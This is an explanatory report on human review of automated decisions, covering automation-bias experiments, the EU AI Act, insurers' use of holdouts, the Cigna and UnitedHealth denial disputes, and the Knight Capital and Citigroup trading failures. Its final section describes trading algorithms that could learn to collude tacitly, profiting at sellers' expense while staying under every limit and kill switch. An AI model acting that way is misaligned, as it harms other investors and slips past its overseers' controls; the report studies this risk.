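*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports an experiment that tested the effect of time pressure, which the savings bank did not vary for its bankers. The experiment was in pathology, where specialists examine tissue for signs of disease. With an AI's help, participants made some errors that they would have been unlikely to make without it. Time pressure did not make these errors more frequent. This surprised the researchers, who suspect that the way they simulated the pressure may have played a part. But time pressure did make participants rely more on the AI's answer, and their performance fell by more than haste alone seemed to explain.

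A hurried credit officer setting a loan limit could make the same mistake and move the limit too far towards the model's wrong figure. The finding is harder to apply to a refused loan, because the officer can only uphold or reverse the refusal.

Explanations do not always help reviewers. They helped the loan evaluators in *The Power of Disagreement* and in Lu and Zhang's experiment. But an opinion article in The Parliament Magazine describes an experiment in which people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after they were told how the algorithm worked and had used it for several rounds. Walter (2023) cites an online experiment, possibly the same one, whose participants could not identify and improve incorrect recommendations. He concludes that people should monitor AI only in cases where there is proof that they prevent harm.

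Participants' motives may matter as much as the information they see. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used online workers, who try to finish many tasks quickly and had no stake in the answer. Experts doing a task from their own job showed much weaker bias or none. A loan officer may therefore do better than the online experiments suggest, but if her employer pays her for each file she closes, her incentives are much like the online workers'.

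Reviewers could also make their own decision before they see the model's answer. People who see a number first tend to stay close to it, an effect psychologists call anchoring. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants anchored on a score. Their decisions became no more accurate, and in some conditions the racial disparity in them widened.

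The savings bank's experiment shows how deciding first can work in practice, but not whether it helps, because every banker did it. The model still influenced the bankers, who moved towards its rating after forming a first opinion. Deciding first did leave a record of how far each banker moved, which a lender could compare with how the loans turned out.

For refused borrowers, deciding first takes longer and requires the reviewer to assess the whole file unaided, which loan officers have mostly done worse than software. The savings-bank researchers also used a less demanding method. They showed bankers the model's risk rating but hid its recommendation to invest or not, so that the bankers would have to think about the rating instead of copying an answer. A lender could similarly show a reviewer the predicted risk of 9% without the word "refuse", though this would achieve little if she knew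 that the cut-off was 8%.

### Can anyone prove automation bias?

Article 14 of the EU AI Act obliges developers to help overseers "remain aware" of automation bias. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) say they believe this is the first EU rule to name a cognitive bias. They doubt that a court could often establish that the bias had affected a particular decision.

Ben may have upheld any one of the ten wrong refusals because he deferred to the model, misread a payslip, or never received the document that would have changed his mind. The decision looks the same whatever the reason. To show a bias, psychologists usually need many decisions, and they use controlled experiments. Laux and Ruschemeier expect that re-creating a firm's review process as an experiment after a dispute would usually cost too much.

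The right answer may also be unknown or contested. Laux and Ruschemeier discuss an example in which an employer's system selects 30% of female candidates and 40% of male ones. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, below the system developer's fairness standard of 80%, but the employer may still consider the process fair. The two firms would then disagree about whether a reviewer should have rejected the output.

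For now, Laux and Ruschemeier see expert testimony about the conditions of review as the only workable evidence. An expert could look at what the firm told its reviewers about automation bias and check the time stamps on their decisions for signs of inattention. If an officer upheld 400 refusals in four seconds each, the time stamps suggest inattention even if the expert doesn't know which refusals were wrong. Thirty seconds each would be harder to interpret, because some files are simple. Such evidence can show that a firm's process encourages automation bias, which may be enough for a regulator. It is much less helpful to a borrower who has to show why her own application failed.

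The Act also places this duty on the developer, which has less control over the causes of automation bias than the lender using the system. The developer designs the screen and writes the instructions, but the lender decides the workload, the training and how reviewers answer for mistakes. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that the lender's separate duty to appoint competent and trained overseers should include making them aware of the bias, but the Act does not expressly require this. They also worry that developers will think a warning in the manual is enough. In their view, Article 14 requires effective oversight, so the developer's measures should make automation bias less likely.

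The Joint Research Centre's results give some reason to doubt that warnings work. Its researchers told professionals that the generic model could lead them to discriminate, but the professionals still followed it as often as the fair model. A warning about automation bias, rather than discrimination, might work differently.

Laux and Ruschemeier point out that developers could comply with the Act by designing systems that encourage people to overrule them too often. They suggest that the Act may accept the resulting mistakes in order to keep people in charge, but those mistakes would harm the lender and its applicants. The bankers in the Joint Research Centre's experiment would already have done better by following the models more, and a warning against relying on AI would probably have led them to choose even fewer of the applicants who repaid most.

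## How has human review worked in insurance?

Life and health insurers both employ people to check automated recommendations, but life insurers have a stronger commercial reason to find the mistakes. A life insurer loses money when its model's error leads it to charge a smoker a non-smoker's price, whereas a health insurer saves money when it wrongly refuses to pay for a patient's care, unless the patient appeals. The life insurer's reviewers work in underwriting, where the insurer decides whom to cover and at what price. The disputes over Cigna and UnitedHealth, two large American health insurers, concern claims, where the insurer decides what to pay for.

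### Life cover without medical tests

American life insurers traditionally asked applicants for blood and urine samples, and often for their doctor's records, which could take weeks. In accelerated underwriting, a model uses the application form, prescription records and similar data to pick out applicants who can skip the tests. Those applicants get a risk class and a price almost at once, and an underwriter handles the other applicants.

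Most American life insurers now work this way. *From AU to Next Gen*, published by Gen Re, a company that insures other insurers, reports that 82% of the firms in a 2024 survey had fully or partly introduced this approach. Gen Re (2025) found that an average of 59% of applications qualified at the 30 insurers it surveyed. Some of those applications presumably still went to an underwriter, so the share of applicants who skipped the tests would be lower.

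A smoker who applies this way can claim that she doesn't smoke, and the insurer will have no blood test to check her answer. The insurer may not find out for decades, because few people in their forties die soon after buying cover. Munich Re, another company that insures insurers, says that accelerated programmes existed in Canada as early as 2015 but that there are still too few claims to show their effect on mortality.

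### How a random sample measures the model's mistakes

Insurers get an earlier answer from a random holdout, in which they put a random sample of applicants through full underwriting even though the model would have let them skip the tests. An underwriter assigns each applicant a risk class using the test results, and the insurer compares it with the class the model would have given. In a post-issue audit, the insurer checks a random sample of customers after selling them policies, for example against their medical records. A speaker quoted in InsuranceNewsNet's *LIMRA panelists suggest best practices for accelerated underwriting* called holdouts the "gold standard" and recommended using both methods.

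The sample of audited policies has to be random. Insurers also audit policies that look suspicious, but the Society of Actuaries' *Accelerated Underwriting* warns that these targeted audits are less useful for estimating future deaths because they select cases that are more likely to be misclassified.

The usual measure is mortality slippage. Munich Re defines it as the difference between the mortality implied by the class an applicant got through the accelerated process and the mortality implied by the class she would have got after full underwriting. Suppose the model put 100 applicants in the best class, and full underwriting produced these results (all figures invented):

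| Class after full underwriting | Applicants | Expected deaths, relative to the best class |
|---|---|---|
| Best | 90 | 100% |
| Standard | 6 | 150% |
| Smoker | 3 | 300% |
| Should have been refused | 1 | 500% |

The average is 113%, so slippage is 13%. The three smokers and the one uninsurable applicant account for about three-quarters of it. In a Gen Re survey reported in Insurance Business' *Life insurers widen accelerated underwriting*, about 66% of insurers put their slippage between 6% and 15%.

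A small programme can easily get this figure wrong. If one applicant in 100 is uninsurable, there is more than a one-in-three chance that a sample of 100 will include none, in which case the insurer in the example would measure slippage of about 9%. Pooling data helps. By the end of 2023, Munich Re had collected 11 years of results from random holdouts and audits, covering more than 33,000 people in 30 programmes.

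### Why insurers pay for the sample

Suppose an insurer's price allows for $2,000 of expected claims per policy, and the model's mistakes raise claims by 13%, or $260. Testing everyone would avoid that loss, but the tests cost $150 per applicant. The delay also drives away one applicant in ten, each worth $1,500 in profit, which averages another $150 per applicant. Full underwriting therefore costs $300 per applicant and saves $260, so the insurer is better off accepting the model's mistakes.

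If the insurer has 10,000 such applicants and holds out 5% of them, it spends $150,000 on those 500 people and saves $130,000, a net cost of $20,000 to learn where the model is wrong. If it then finds a new data source that identifies two of every three undisclosed smokers, it saves about $800,000 on the next 10,000 policies, minus the cost of the data.

Insurers use this human review for profit, and it avoids two problems that hamper the review of loans. The underwriter has a blood test that was not among the model's inputs, and the insurer does not have to wait for policyholders to die to learn about its errors.

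The holdout sample corrects few errors by itself. If the model misclassifies 1,000 of the 10,000 applicants, a 5% holdout finds about 50 of them, and the other 950 get the wrong price. Munich Re therefore calls holdouts a tool for measurement and criticises insurers that use them as a "double-check" on accelerated decisions. It adds that it is sometimes unclear whether anyone uses the results to improve the programme. Advisers who sell the policies also object to holdouts, which make their customers wait longer.

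### Which errors the sample leaves

Holdouts work well for finding customers who pay too little. They can also be used to find customers who pay too much, but slippage is an average, so an overcharged applicant partly offsets an undercharged one. An insurer that watches only the average could overcharge some healthy people for years without noticing.

The sample also includes only people whom the model would have accelerated. If the model wrongly sends more applicants from one ethnic group for blood tests, the holdouts won't show it. An underwriter reviews those applicants and may give them the right price, but they have to wait for weeks and some will give up. This resembles the selective labels problem in credit, except that the insurer has data on the people it didn't accelerate and could compare the groups.

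Finally, the comparison treats the underwriter's decision as correct. If a pharmacy database lists another person's heart medicine under the applicant's name, the model and the underwriter may both set her premium too high, and the case will count as agreement.

### Cigna's batches of denials

In 2023 ProPublica, an American investigative news organisation, reported on PxDx, a Cigna system for checking claims. Cigna listed the tests and procedures it considered acceptable for each diagnosis. The system flagged claims that didn't match the list, and company doctors signed off on the denials. According to company documents, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022 and spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

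Cigna doctors spent a total of 100 hours denying 300,000 claims. At ten minutes per claim, the work would have taken 50,000 hours. Former employees told ProPublica that doctors approved the denials in batches. Public Citizen's *Pro Publica reports that health insurer Cigna doctors denied 300,000 claims* reproduces a passage in which one doctor said it took "all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time".

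Many American states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer rejects it for medical reasons. Regulators told ProPublica that they expect the doctor to examine the patient's records and the coverage policy. Dave Jones, a former California insurance commissioner, found it hard to imagine that reviews lasting seconds complied with state law, and thought such reviews warranted an investigation.

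Cigna rejected ProPublica's account. In Becker's *Cigna physicians deny claims en masse without reading them*, a spokesperson said that the system speeds up payment for routine, low-cost screenings and pays some claims automatically. Becker's adds that nobody outside the company knew how many claims the system approved or passed to doctors. The 300,000 denials could be a large or a small share of the claims PxDx handled.

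If the reported time of 1.2 seconds is right, the doctors' review was token whether or not the denials required medical judgement. Cigna's defence has some force if most of the mismatches were billing errors, such as a wrong code, because a doctor has little to consider in such a case, but then the doctor's signature adds nothing to the decision. If the denials did require medical judgement, nobody could have exercised it in that time.

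Cigna also set time targets for slower reviews. ProPublica later reported that the company's internal dashboards from early 2022 listed four minutes for deciding whether to authorise a treatment in advance, and four and a half minutes for a decision about leaving hospital. PNHP, a doctors' group that campaigns for public health insurance, republished the report. Debby Day, a former medical director at Cigna, recalled colleagues telling her they couldn't do the cases well in four minutes.

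Four minutes is 200 times as long as 1.2 seconds. A doctor could read a short file in four minutes, but probably not the file of a patient with a complicated case.

Suzanne Kisting-Leung and Ayesha Smiley, members of Cigna's health plans, sued the company in a federal court in California, according to The Hospitalist. Their complaint alleges that Cigna failed to give claims the "thorough, fair, and objective" review that state rules require. Cigna says that it uses the technology to verify coding. *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, an article in HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of insurers, lists Cigna, UnitedHealth and Humana as still fighting lawsuits over automated denials.

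### The dispute over nH Predict

The UnitedHealth case concerns Medicare Advantage, in which private insurers provide US government-funded health cover for older people. After a hospital stay, some patients move to a skilled nursing facility for daily nursing or physiotherapy. UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth manages this care. naviHealth's nH Predict model compares each patient with a database of about six million earlier patients and estimates, among other things, how long the patient will need to stay in the facility.

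#### What the plaintiffs allege

Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old man from Wisconsin, fractured his leg and ankle in the spring of 2022. According to HEALTH CARE un-covered, UnitedHealth paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died. His estate and another family sued UnitedHealth in November 2023, and more plaintiffs have joined since. The plaintiffs say the company used nH Predict in place of doctors to end patients' cover.

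The *Amended Complaint* (2024) also alleges that staff had almost no freedom to disagree with the model. It alleges that UnitedHealth set targets to keep nursing stays within 1% of the length nH Predict projected, and that the company disciplined and dismissed employees who deviated. For a projected stay of 20 days, 1% is less than five hours. If the target applied to each patient, staff would have had no practical power to override the model. If it applied to the average over many patients, a coordinator could have kept one patient longer, but only by sending another home early.

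The lawsuit's best-known claim is that nH Predict has a "90% error rate". That figure is the share of appealed denials that were reversed, and the plaintiffs say only about 0.2% of patients appealed. At those rates, 10,000 denials would lead to 20 appeals and 18 reversals, and nobody would have checked the other 9,980 denials. Patients with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the error rate among all denials could be far below 90%. It could still be high, though, and UnitedHealth would have little reason to measure it.

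#### How UnitedHealth replies

UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) describes a process in which nH Predict never denies care. About 2,000 care coordinators, who are nurses, physiotherapists and other licensed professionals, may approve care but not refuse it. If a coordinator can't tell whether a patient still qualifies, she refers the case to one of about 122 medical directors, who are all doctors. The medical director applies Medicare's criteria to the individual patient without relying on nH Predict. New medical directors train for eight to twelve weeks.

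The company's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), filed on 4 September, denies the complaint's paragraph about the 1% target and discipline. It also argues that patients should have completed the appeals process before suing.

On paper, the medical directors meet most of the conditions for meaningful human involvement, because they have authority, training and information about the patient. The number of doctors doesn't show how much time each has for a case, or what happens to a doctor who often disagrees with the model.

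Even if UnitedHealth's account is accurate, nH Predict can affect the outcome before a doctor is involved. Coordinators use it to help decide when to review whether a patient still needs care, although the company says they make the final choice of date themselves. If the model projects 20 days, a coordinator might schedule a review for day 18 instead of day 30. The doctor may then judge the case entirely on its merits, but the patient faces a possible refusal twelve days earlier. A study of the doctors' decisions alone would miss this effect of the prediction on how often the insurer reviews a patient's care. The effect may be small, because Medicare requires regular assessments anyway.

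#### What the court has decided

The court has not decided whether nH Predict replaced doctors. In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. He let two contract claims continue because UnitedHealth's policy documents said that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions. The plaintiffs can try to show that the company broke that promise.

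UnitedHealth then asked to limit the first stage of evidence-gathering to whether nH Predict had replaced doctors in the named plaintiffs' cases. Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins refused in September 2025. In the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026), dated 9 March, she ordered the company to hand over:

- documents on how nH Predict works, what it was meant to achieve and whether its developers designed it to supplant doctors' decisions
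- documents on any savings that UnitedHealth expected on post-hospital care when it bought naviHealth
- records of how naviHealth evaluated, paid and disciplined the coordinators and medical directors who make recommendations on this care, going back to November 2017
- documents from the company's internal AI review board about nH Predict

She let UnitedHealth withhold the model's source code, data and medical guidelines. That seems right for a dispute about human review, because the staff records could show what happened to a coordinator who thought a patient needed 30 days when nH Predict had calculated 20, whereas the code would show only how the model calculated that figure.

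The order also cites an October 2024 report by the staff of a US Senate subcommittee, which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for post-hospital care more than doubled after the company began using naviHealth and nH Predict. The increase is consistent with the plaintiffs' account, but it doesn't show how many of the extra denials were wrong or whether the model caused them.

The case was still far from a verdict in late 2026. The District Court's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gave the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to ask to represent all affected customers, and scheduled the case to be ready for trial around 6 December 2027. These dates may have moved, because on 1 September the court's *Scheduling Order* (2026) gave the plaintiffs' experts an extra month and required both sides to propose other extensions.

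In *Plaintiffs' Response to Motion to Amend* (2026), the plaintiffs make the unusual argument that customers paid premiums partly for a promised method of reviewing claims, and would have paid less had they known that nH Predict would replace it. If a court accepts this, a customer could recover money without proving that her claim was wrongly denied, because the missing review would itself be the loss. That would avoid the difficulty a borrower faces when she has to show that a careful reviewer would have approved her loan.

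### How few people appeal

HEALTH CARE un-covered reports that in 2023 Medicare Advantage insurers ruled on nearly 50 million requests to authorise care in advance and refused 3.2 million. Patients or their doctors appealed about 12% of the refusals, and more than 80% of those appeals succeeded.

That means more than 300,000 reversals, but about 2.8 million refusals went unchallenged. If a tenth of these were wrong, that would be 280,000 mistakes, almost as many as the appeals corrected. The 12% is much higher than the 0.2% in the lawsuit, so the two figures must cover different groups or count appeals differently.

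HEALTH CARE un-covered says federal investigators found that about 95% of appealed refusals for skilled nursing ended in approval, compared with 97% for requests that naviHealth had processed. This small gap is weak evidence against nH Predict itself. It suggests that insurers refuse too many of these requests with or without that model, or at least too many of those that patients appeal.

A high success rate on appeal also shows that the second reviewer is doing something useful. She may have new medical records, or she may read the file more carefully. Either way, a health insurer can learn about its mistakes from appeals, much as a life insurer learns from holdouts. It would learn more by reviewing a random sample of unchallenged refusals, but it would then have to pay the claims it had wrongly refused, whereas a life insurer can use the mistakes it finds to set more accurate prices.

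### What insurance rules ask of the reviewer

California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, is the law that most directly addresses the disputes over claims. Only a licensed doctor, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issue, may deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity, so an AI tool may not make that decision. The reviewer must consider the patient's history, circumstances and own doctor's recommendation. A tool that assists with the decision must not rely solely on data about groups of other patients.

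This law sets no minimum review time, so a doctor who rejected 50 claims on medical grounds in four minutes might comply, though one who did so in ten seconds would plainly break it. The law also lets insurers automate approvals, which makes sense for patients because they have no reason to contest an approval.

SB 1120 would probably not have helped Lokken even if he had lived in California, because federal law overrides most state rules on Medicare Advantage plans. The federal agency that runs Medicare requires a doctor or other suitable professional to review a refusal on medical grounds before the insurer issues it. In February 2024, the agency told insurers that a predicted length of stay cannot by itself justify ending a patient's care.

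Colorado's rules address underwriting. A 2021 law bars insurers from using outside consumer data or models in ways that unfairly discriminate, for example by race. A 2023 regulation applied the law to life insurers, and the state later extended that regulation to motor and health insurers. The regulation requires insurers to document and test their data and models, and to make senior managers responsible for them. The rules cover some errors that random holdouts miss, because an insurer that looks only for undercharged customers could still treat racial groups differently.

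The National Association of Insurance Commissioners, which brings together US state insurance regulators, adopted a model bulletin on AI in December 2023. It applies only in states that issue it, and more than twenty have done so. Under the bulletin, insurers must have a written programme for managing AI, with controls that reflect the risk to consumers. That risk depends partly on how far people are involved in the final decision. An insurer could therefore justify lighter controls by pointing to its reviewers, so the bulletin works badly if nobody checks whether their review is real.

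In August 2025 the European Insurance and Occupational Pensions Authority (EIOPA), an EU agency, published an opinion on how insurers should govern AI. It covers AI systems that the EU's AI Act neither prohibits nor classifies as high-risk, such as those used for motor pricing and most claims handling. EIOPA expects insurers to assign responsibility for human oversight, train the staff involved, and match the oversight to the risk.

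| Rule | Must a person decide the individual case? | What it asks of that person or the insurer |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 1120 | Yes, if the insurer refuses, delays or changes care on medical grounds | A qualified clinician considers the patient's own circumstances |
| Medicare rules | Yes, for refusals on medical grounds | A qualified professional looks beyond the predicted length of stay |
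| Colorado's regulation | No | The insurer tests and documents its models |
| Model bulletin | No | The insurer weighs human involvement when it sets its controls |
| EIOPA's opinion | No | The insurer trains staff and oversees AI in proportion to its risk |

The rules on medical claims strictly limit who can decide them, probably because states already required doctors to make these decisions before insurers had AI. Life insurance underwriting has no such tradition. Colorado's regulation requires insurers to handle complaints and to explain adverse decisions clearly enough for customers to act on them, but it gives applicants no right to have an underwriter review the decision if a model puts them in too expensive a class.

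## What can people control in algorithmic trading?

A refused borrower can ask someone to review the decision about her. Data protection rights to human review seldom apply in trading, because a fund's order to buy 50,000 shares is not a decision about any particular person. A mistaken order harms whoever happens to be trading the same shares. The rules therefore protect markets more than individuals. They require firms to limit, monitor and stop their own systems, but they give other investors no right to have an order reviewed.

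Orders also move too fast for anyone inside the firm to approve each one. In 2012 a fault at Knight Capital, an American broker, turned just 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in about 45 minutes. Approving the customer orders first would not have helped, because they were ordinary and the fault lay in the software that split them up.

### The controls that firms must have

The main EU requirements are in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017). Britain kept the regulation when it left the EU, and most of the controls are in the FCA's *Chapter II Resilience of Trading Systems*, last updated in October 2025. In the United States, brokers with direct access to an exchange must follow Rule 15c3-5. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets, adopted the rule in 2010 and described its main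 parts in the *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) against Knight.

| Control | EU regulation | US Rule 15c3-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | In a separate test environment, with sign-off by a person whom senior managers choose | No set procedure, but the SEC treats the orderly release of code as part of a general duty to manage risk |
| Limits on orders | Price, value, size and number of messages | Price, size and duplicates, plus a credit or capital limit for the whole firm |
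| Real-time monitoring | By the trader and an independent risk team, with alerts within five seconds | No fixed time for alerts |
| Kill switch | Required | Not named |
| Annual review | Risk staff write a report, which auditors check and senior managers approve | The firm reviews its controls and the chief executive certifies them |

The EU regulation also requires a control that counts how often a strategy has run and, after a set number of repeats, switches the system off until a designated employee turns it back on. This is a better use of a person than most forms of supervision, because trading stays off if she does nothing, whereas it would continue after an ordinary alert.

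The independent risk team must not report to the traders it monitors and must have enough authority to challenge them. Compliance staff must have access to the kill switch or be in constant contact with someone who does. The regulation also requires the firm to know which algorithm, trader or client is behind each order, so that it can use the switch selectively.

Overrides work very differently in trading than in lending. In lending, the ICO wants a reviewer to be able to change a model's decision. But if an automatic check blocks a trading order, the EU regulation lets the firm override the block only temporarily, for a specific trade and in exceptional circumstances. The risk team must verify the order and a designated person must authorise it, so the trader who wants the deal cannot release it alone.

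That procedure suits a hard block. With a soft block, the trader who made the mistake also decides whether to dismiss the warning. Firms use soft blocks because many unusual orders are legitimate, and referring each of them to a risk manager would take time and cause the firm to miss trades.

### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight's order router, which divided customers' orders and sent the pieces to exchanges, contained an old function called Power Peg. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on its servers. The function relied on a counter to stop it once an order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not test whether Power Peg still worked.

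In July 2012 Knight wrote code for a New York Stock Exchange programme that would start on 1 August. Knight intended the new code to replace Power Peg, and reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on. On any server that still had the old code, the setting would therefore start Power Peg.

| When | What happened | What could have stopped it |
|---|---|---|
| From 27 July | A technician failed to copy the new code to one of the router's eight servers | A second technician's check, which Knight did not require |
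| 8:01 to 9:30 on 1 August | An internal system sent staff 97 emails containing the words "Power Peg disabled" | Someone reading them, but Knight had not designed them as alerts and staff generally ignored them |
| 9:30 | The market opened, and the eighth server began to send orders without stopping | An automatic limit on the router's output, which Knight did not have |
| Soon after | Senior staff saw a large position building up in one account | A decision to disconnect the router, for which Knight had no procedure |
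| Over the next 45 minutes | Technology staff removed the new code from the seven healthy servers, which started Power Peg there as well | The same decision |

By the end, Knight had bought $3.5 billion more of some shares than it had sold, and sold $3.15 billion more of others than it had bought. It lost over $460 million on these positions. The fault also distorted the prices other investors got, making some better and some worse. In 37 stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight's trades made up over half the volume.

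Knight had a $2 million limit on the account where the positions collected, but had not linked the limit to any control that could stop orders. If the positions grew at an even pace, they passed $2 million in about a second. An automatic stop at that level could have halted the orders before a person had finished reading the first alert.

The screen that senior staff were watching did not show the account's limit, so they had to remember it. It also gave no alerts and fell behind when trading was heavy. Because the account held positions from several sources, staff could not quickly tell where the new ones came from.

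Knight's technology staff had 45 minutes and presumably the authority to disconnect the router. They did not understand the fault and searched for it while the router kept trading. Disconnecting the router would have required no diagnosis, but it would have interrupted customers' orders at a firm that handled about 10% of trading in listed American shares. A technician may well hesitate to do that without instructions. The SEC concluded that the staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system.

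Knight had also reviewed its controls, as Rule 15c3-5 requires. Staff mainly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked, so they did not ask what would happen if the router itself failed. In October 2011 the firm had lost nearly $7.5 million when one desk accidentally used test data to produce live quotes. It fixed that problem without considering whether other systems could send mistaken orders. In March 2012 the chief executive certified only that Knight had "processes" to comply, and did not notice that this fell short of what the rule required.

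The SEC (2013) settled with Knight for $12 million in its first enforcement action under the rule. Knight's trading loss was 38 times as large. The risk of such a loss already gave Knight a far stronger commercial reason to install a limit than the fine did, but Knight apparently had not imagined this failure.

### Citigroup, 2 May 2022

The software at Citigroup's London trading business mostly did what its designers intended, and a person made the mistake. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) investigated, as did the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises the financial soundness of banks and large investment firms. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) gives the fullest timeline, while the PRA's *Final Notice* (2024) covers more of the history.

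On the morning of a British bank holiday, a trader wanted to sell European shares worth $58 million to offset part of a client's trade. A tool that could have helped build the order was unavailable. At 08:54 the trader used the order system directly and typed 58 million into the field for the number of index units instead of the field for the dollar value. Each unit was worth about $7,700, so this created a basket of 349 orders worth $444 billion.

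The trader then checked the total in a field that showed an incorrect figure. A price feed was down, so the system had multiplied the quantity by −1 and displayed −58,000,000, which looked right. Other fields on the same screen showed the true value.

At 08:56 a single pop-up listed 711 warnings. Only the first 18 were visible, and reading the rest meant scrolling through about 40 screens. The trader could choose "Cancel all" or "Override soft warnings", and chose to override. A second pop-up then showed the value of the remaining orders as about $196 billion, some 3,400 times what the trader intended. The trader clicked "OK". The first orders reached the trading algorithm at 08:56:40, so the trader must have dealt with both pop-ups in well under a minute.

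| What happened to the basket | Orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Entered by the trader | 349 | $444 billion |
| Stopped by hard blocks | 58 | $248 billion |
| Rejected because of missing data or closed markets | 7 | $7 billion |
| Suspended by automatic controls after trading began | 242 | $163 billion |
| Still free to trade when the trader cancelled | 42 | $24.6 billion |

The hard blocks stopped more than half of the basket's value, but they applied to each stock separately, at $2 billion or 200 million shares, and none covered the whole basket. Citigroup's New York desk had used a hard block on whole baskets since May 2013, most recently set at $4 billion. According to the FCA, such a block would have prevented the incident.

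The trader got a soft warning about the basket's total value because it exceeded $100 million. The PRA says this warning was at the bottom of the list. It didn't show the total because the system lacked the market data to calculate it.

Better design could have fixed the long list, but the second pop-up was short, showed the right figure and still failed. An earlier incident in the PRA's account suggests why. In November 2020, a trader on the same desk closed a warning about a different problem in the same system, and explained that traders often got that pop-up. When a warning usually appears on sound orders, traders get into the habit of dismissing it. This is almost the opposite of automation bias, because the computer was right and the person ignored it.

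Citigroup's internal auditors had reported in August 2020 that managers did not monitor whether traders were right to override soft blocks in this system. In a separate system that quoted prices to clients, traders changed a size limit about 985 times in 14 months without the required approval, which they didn't know they needed. Only 31 of these changes raised the limit, but a limit does little to constrain traders who can change it without anyone noticing.

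#### Who was watching

The desk that monitored Citigroup's own algorithmic orders was short of staff, and one post had been vacant for a year. At 08:48, a few minutes before the mistake, it handed its work to another desk because of planned leave. The covering desk normally looked after clients' orders.

Between 08:56:40 and 08:56:46, Citigroup's monitoring system showed 284 alerts, one for each large order. Nobody on the covering desk escalated them. European share prices were falling, and the desk was answering clients' questions, calling other trading desks and reading the news to find the cause. It did not at first connect the fall with Citigroup's own orders.

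A second team monitored trading for signs of disorder. Its system had filtered out 226 of the 234 alerts about suspended orders. The team emailed the covering desk at 09:31, got no answer, and followed up four hours later.

The trader found the mistake while checking something else. At 09:07 the trader opened a risk screen, which showed a large and growing bet against European shares. The trader had expected a bet of over $1 billion in the other direction. The trader needed several attempts to cancel the order and succeeded at 09:10:30. By then the algorithm had sold $1.4 billion of shares. Assuming it sold at its average pace throughout, it sold about $350 million of that after the trader opened the risk screen.

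The alerts were almost immediate, but it took a person 14 minutes to stop the trading. A five-second alert requirement does little if the people who get the alerts are busy. Citigroup was lucky that the trader had picked an algorithm that spreads its sales over the day, because a faster one would have sold far more in 14 minutes.

#### The cost and the fines

Citigroup lost $48 million. An index of European shares fell by just over 4% within five minutes of the first sales, though the FCA says only that the trades "coincided" with the fall. The FCA fined the firm £27.8 million and the PRA fined it £33.9 million, about £61.6 million in total. Both regulators cut their fines by 30% because the firm settled.

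Citigroup added a $4 billion hard block for whole baskets on 13 May, eleven days after the incident and nine years after New York got one. It also cut the limit for each stock from $2 billion to $250 million. Another control suspended trading in a stock if its price moved too far after the order arrived. Citigroup returned that limit to 5%, having widened it to 15% when markets became volatile in March 2020 and never reviewed the change.

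A $4 billion limit would still allow a mistaken order of $3 billion, more than 50 times what the trader wanted to sell. A lower limit would catch more mistakes but also stop more genuine trades. Each firm has to choose its limit, and the desk that earns money from large trades will usually prefer a high one.

The PRA treated the case as more serious because it had repeatedly criticised Citigroup's trading controls since 2018 and because there had been earlier incidents. In May 2021 a Citigroup system sent an exchange about 600 orders a second in a single stock, more than a million in total. The exchange noticed the abnormal activity at 14:27, and Citigroup's staff stopped it by 14:45. A software bug had switched off the check for duplicate orders. That check also produced the alerts, so the people monitoring the system saw nothing wrong.

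Citigroup told the PRA that it would fix the remaining problems by the end of 2025. By then, more than seven years would have passed since the PRA first raised its concerns, even though mistakes like these cost the firm money.

### Harm that looks like profit

Knight and Citigroup both lost money, so their profit and loss figures eventually revealed a problem. The Citigroup trader spotted the mistake through a risk screen, and one of Knight's trading groups had a control that automatically shut down some strategies if they lost too much. Controls like these work poorly against an algorithm that profits by harming other investors.

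Some of these strategies are plainly illegal. An algorithm might place large orders and cancel them before they trade, which gives other investors a false impression of demand and moves the price in the firm's favour. The EU regulation requires firms to run automated surveillance for this kind of manipulation. Harm is much harder to detect when it comes from several firms' algorithms together and no single order looks suspicious.

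An invented example shows how this could happen. Two funds know that a share trading at $100 is worth $112. Every 1,000 shares they buy raises the price by $1, and they pay the final price for all of them.

| | Each fund buys | Final price | Profit per fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| The funds compete | 4,000 shares | $108 | $16,000 |
| Both hold back | 3,000 shares | $106 | $18,000 |

Both funds earn more by holding back. The people who sell to them get $106 instead of $108 for a share worth $112, and everyone else can learn less from the market price about what the share is worth. Each fund's supervisor sees smaller orders, less risk and higher profit. The funds' trading would not trigger any of the limits on price, size or messages, or give anyone a reason to use the kill switch.

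Human traders would find this hard to sustain without an agreement, because each fund is tempted to cheat. If one buys 4,500 shares while the other buys 3,000, the price rises to $107.50 and the fund that cheats makes $20,250.

#### How algorithms could learn to hold back

*AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) tested whether algorithms could reach such an outcome on their own. It simulated a market in which several speculators know an asset's true value. Other participants trade at random or respond only to the price, and a market maker sets the price.

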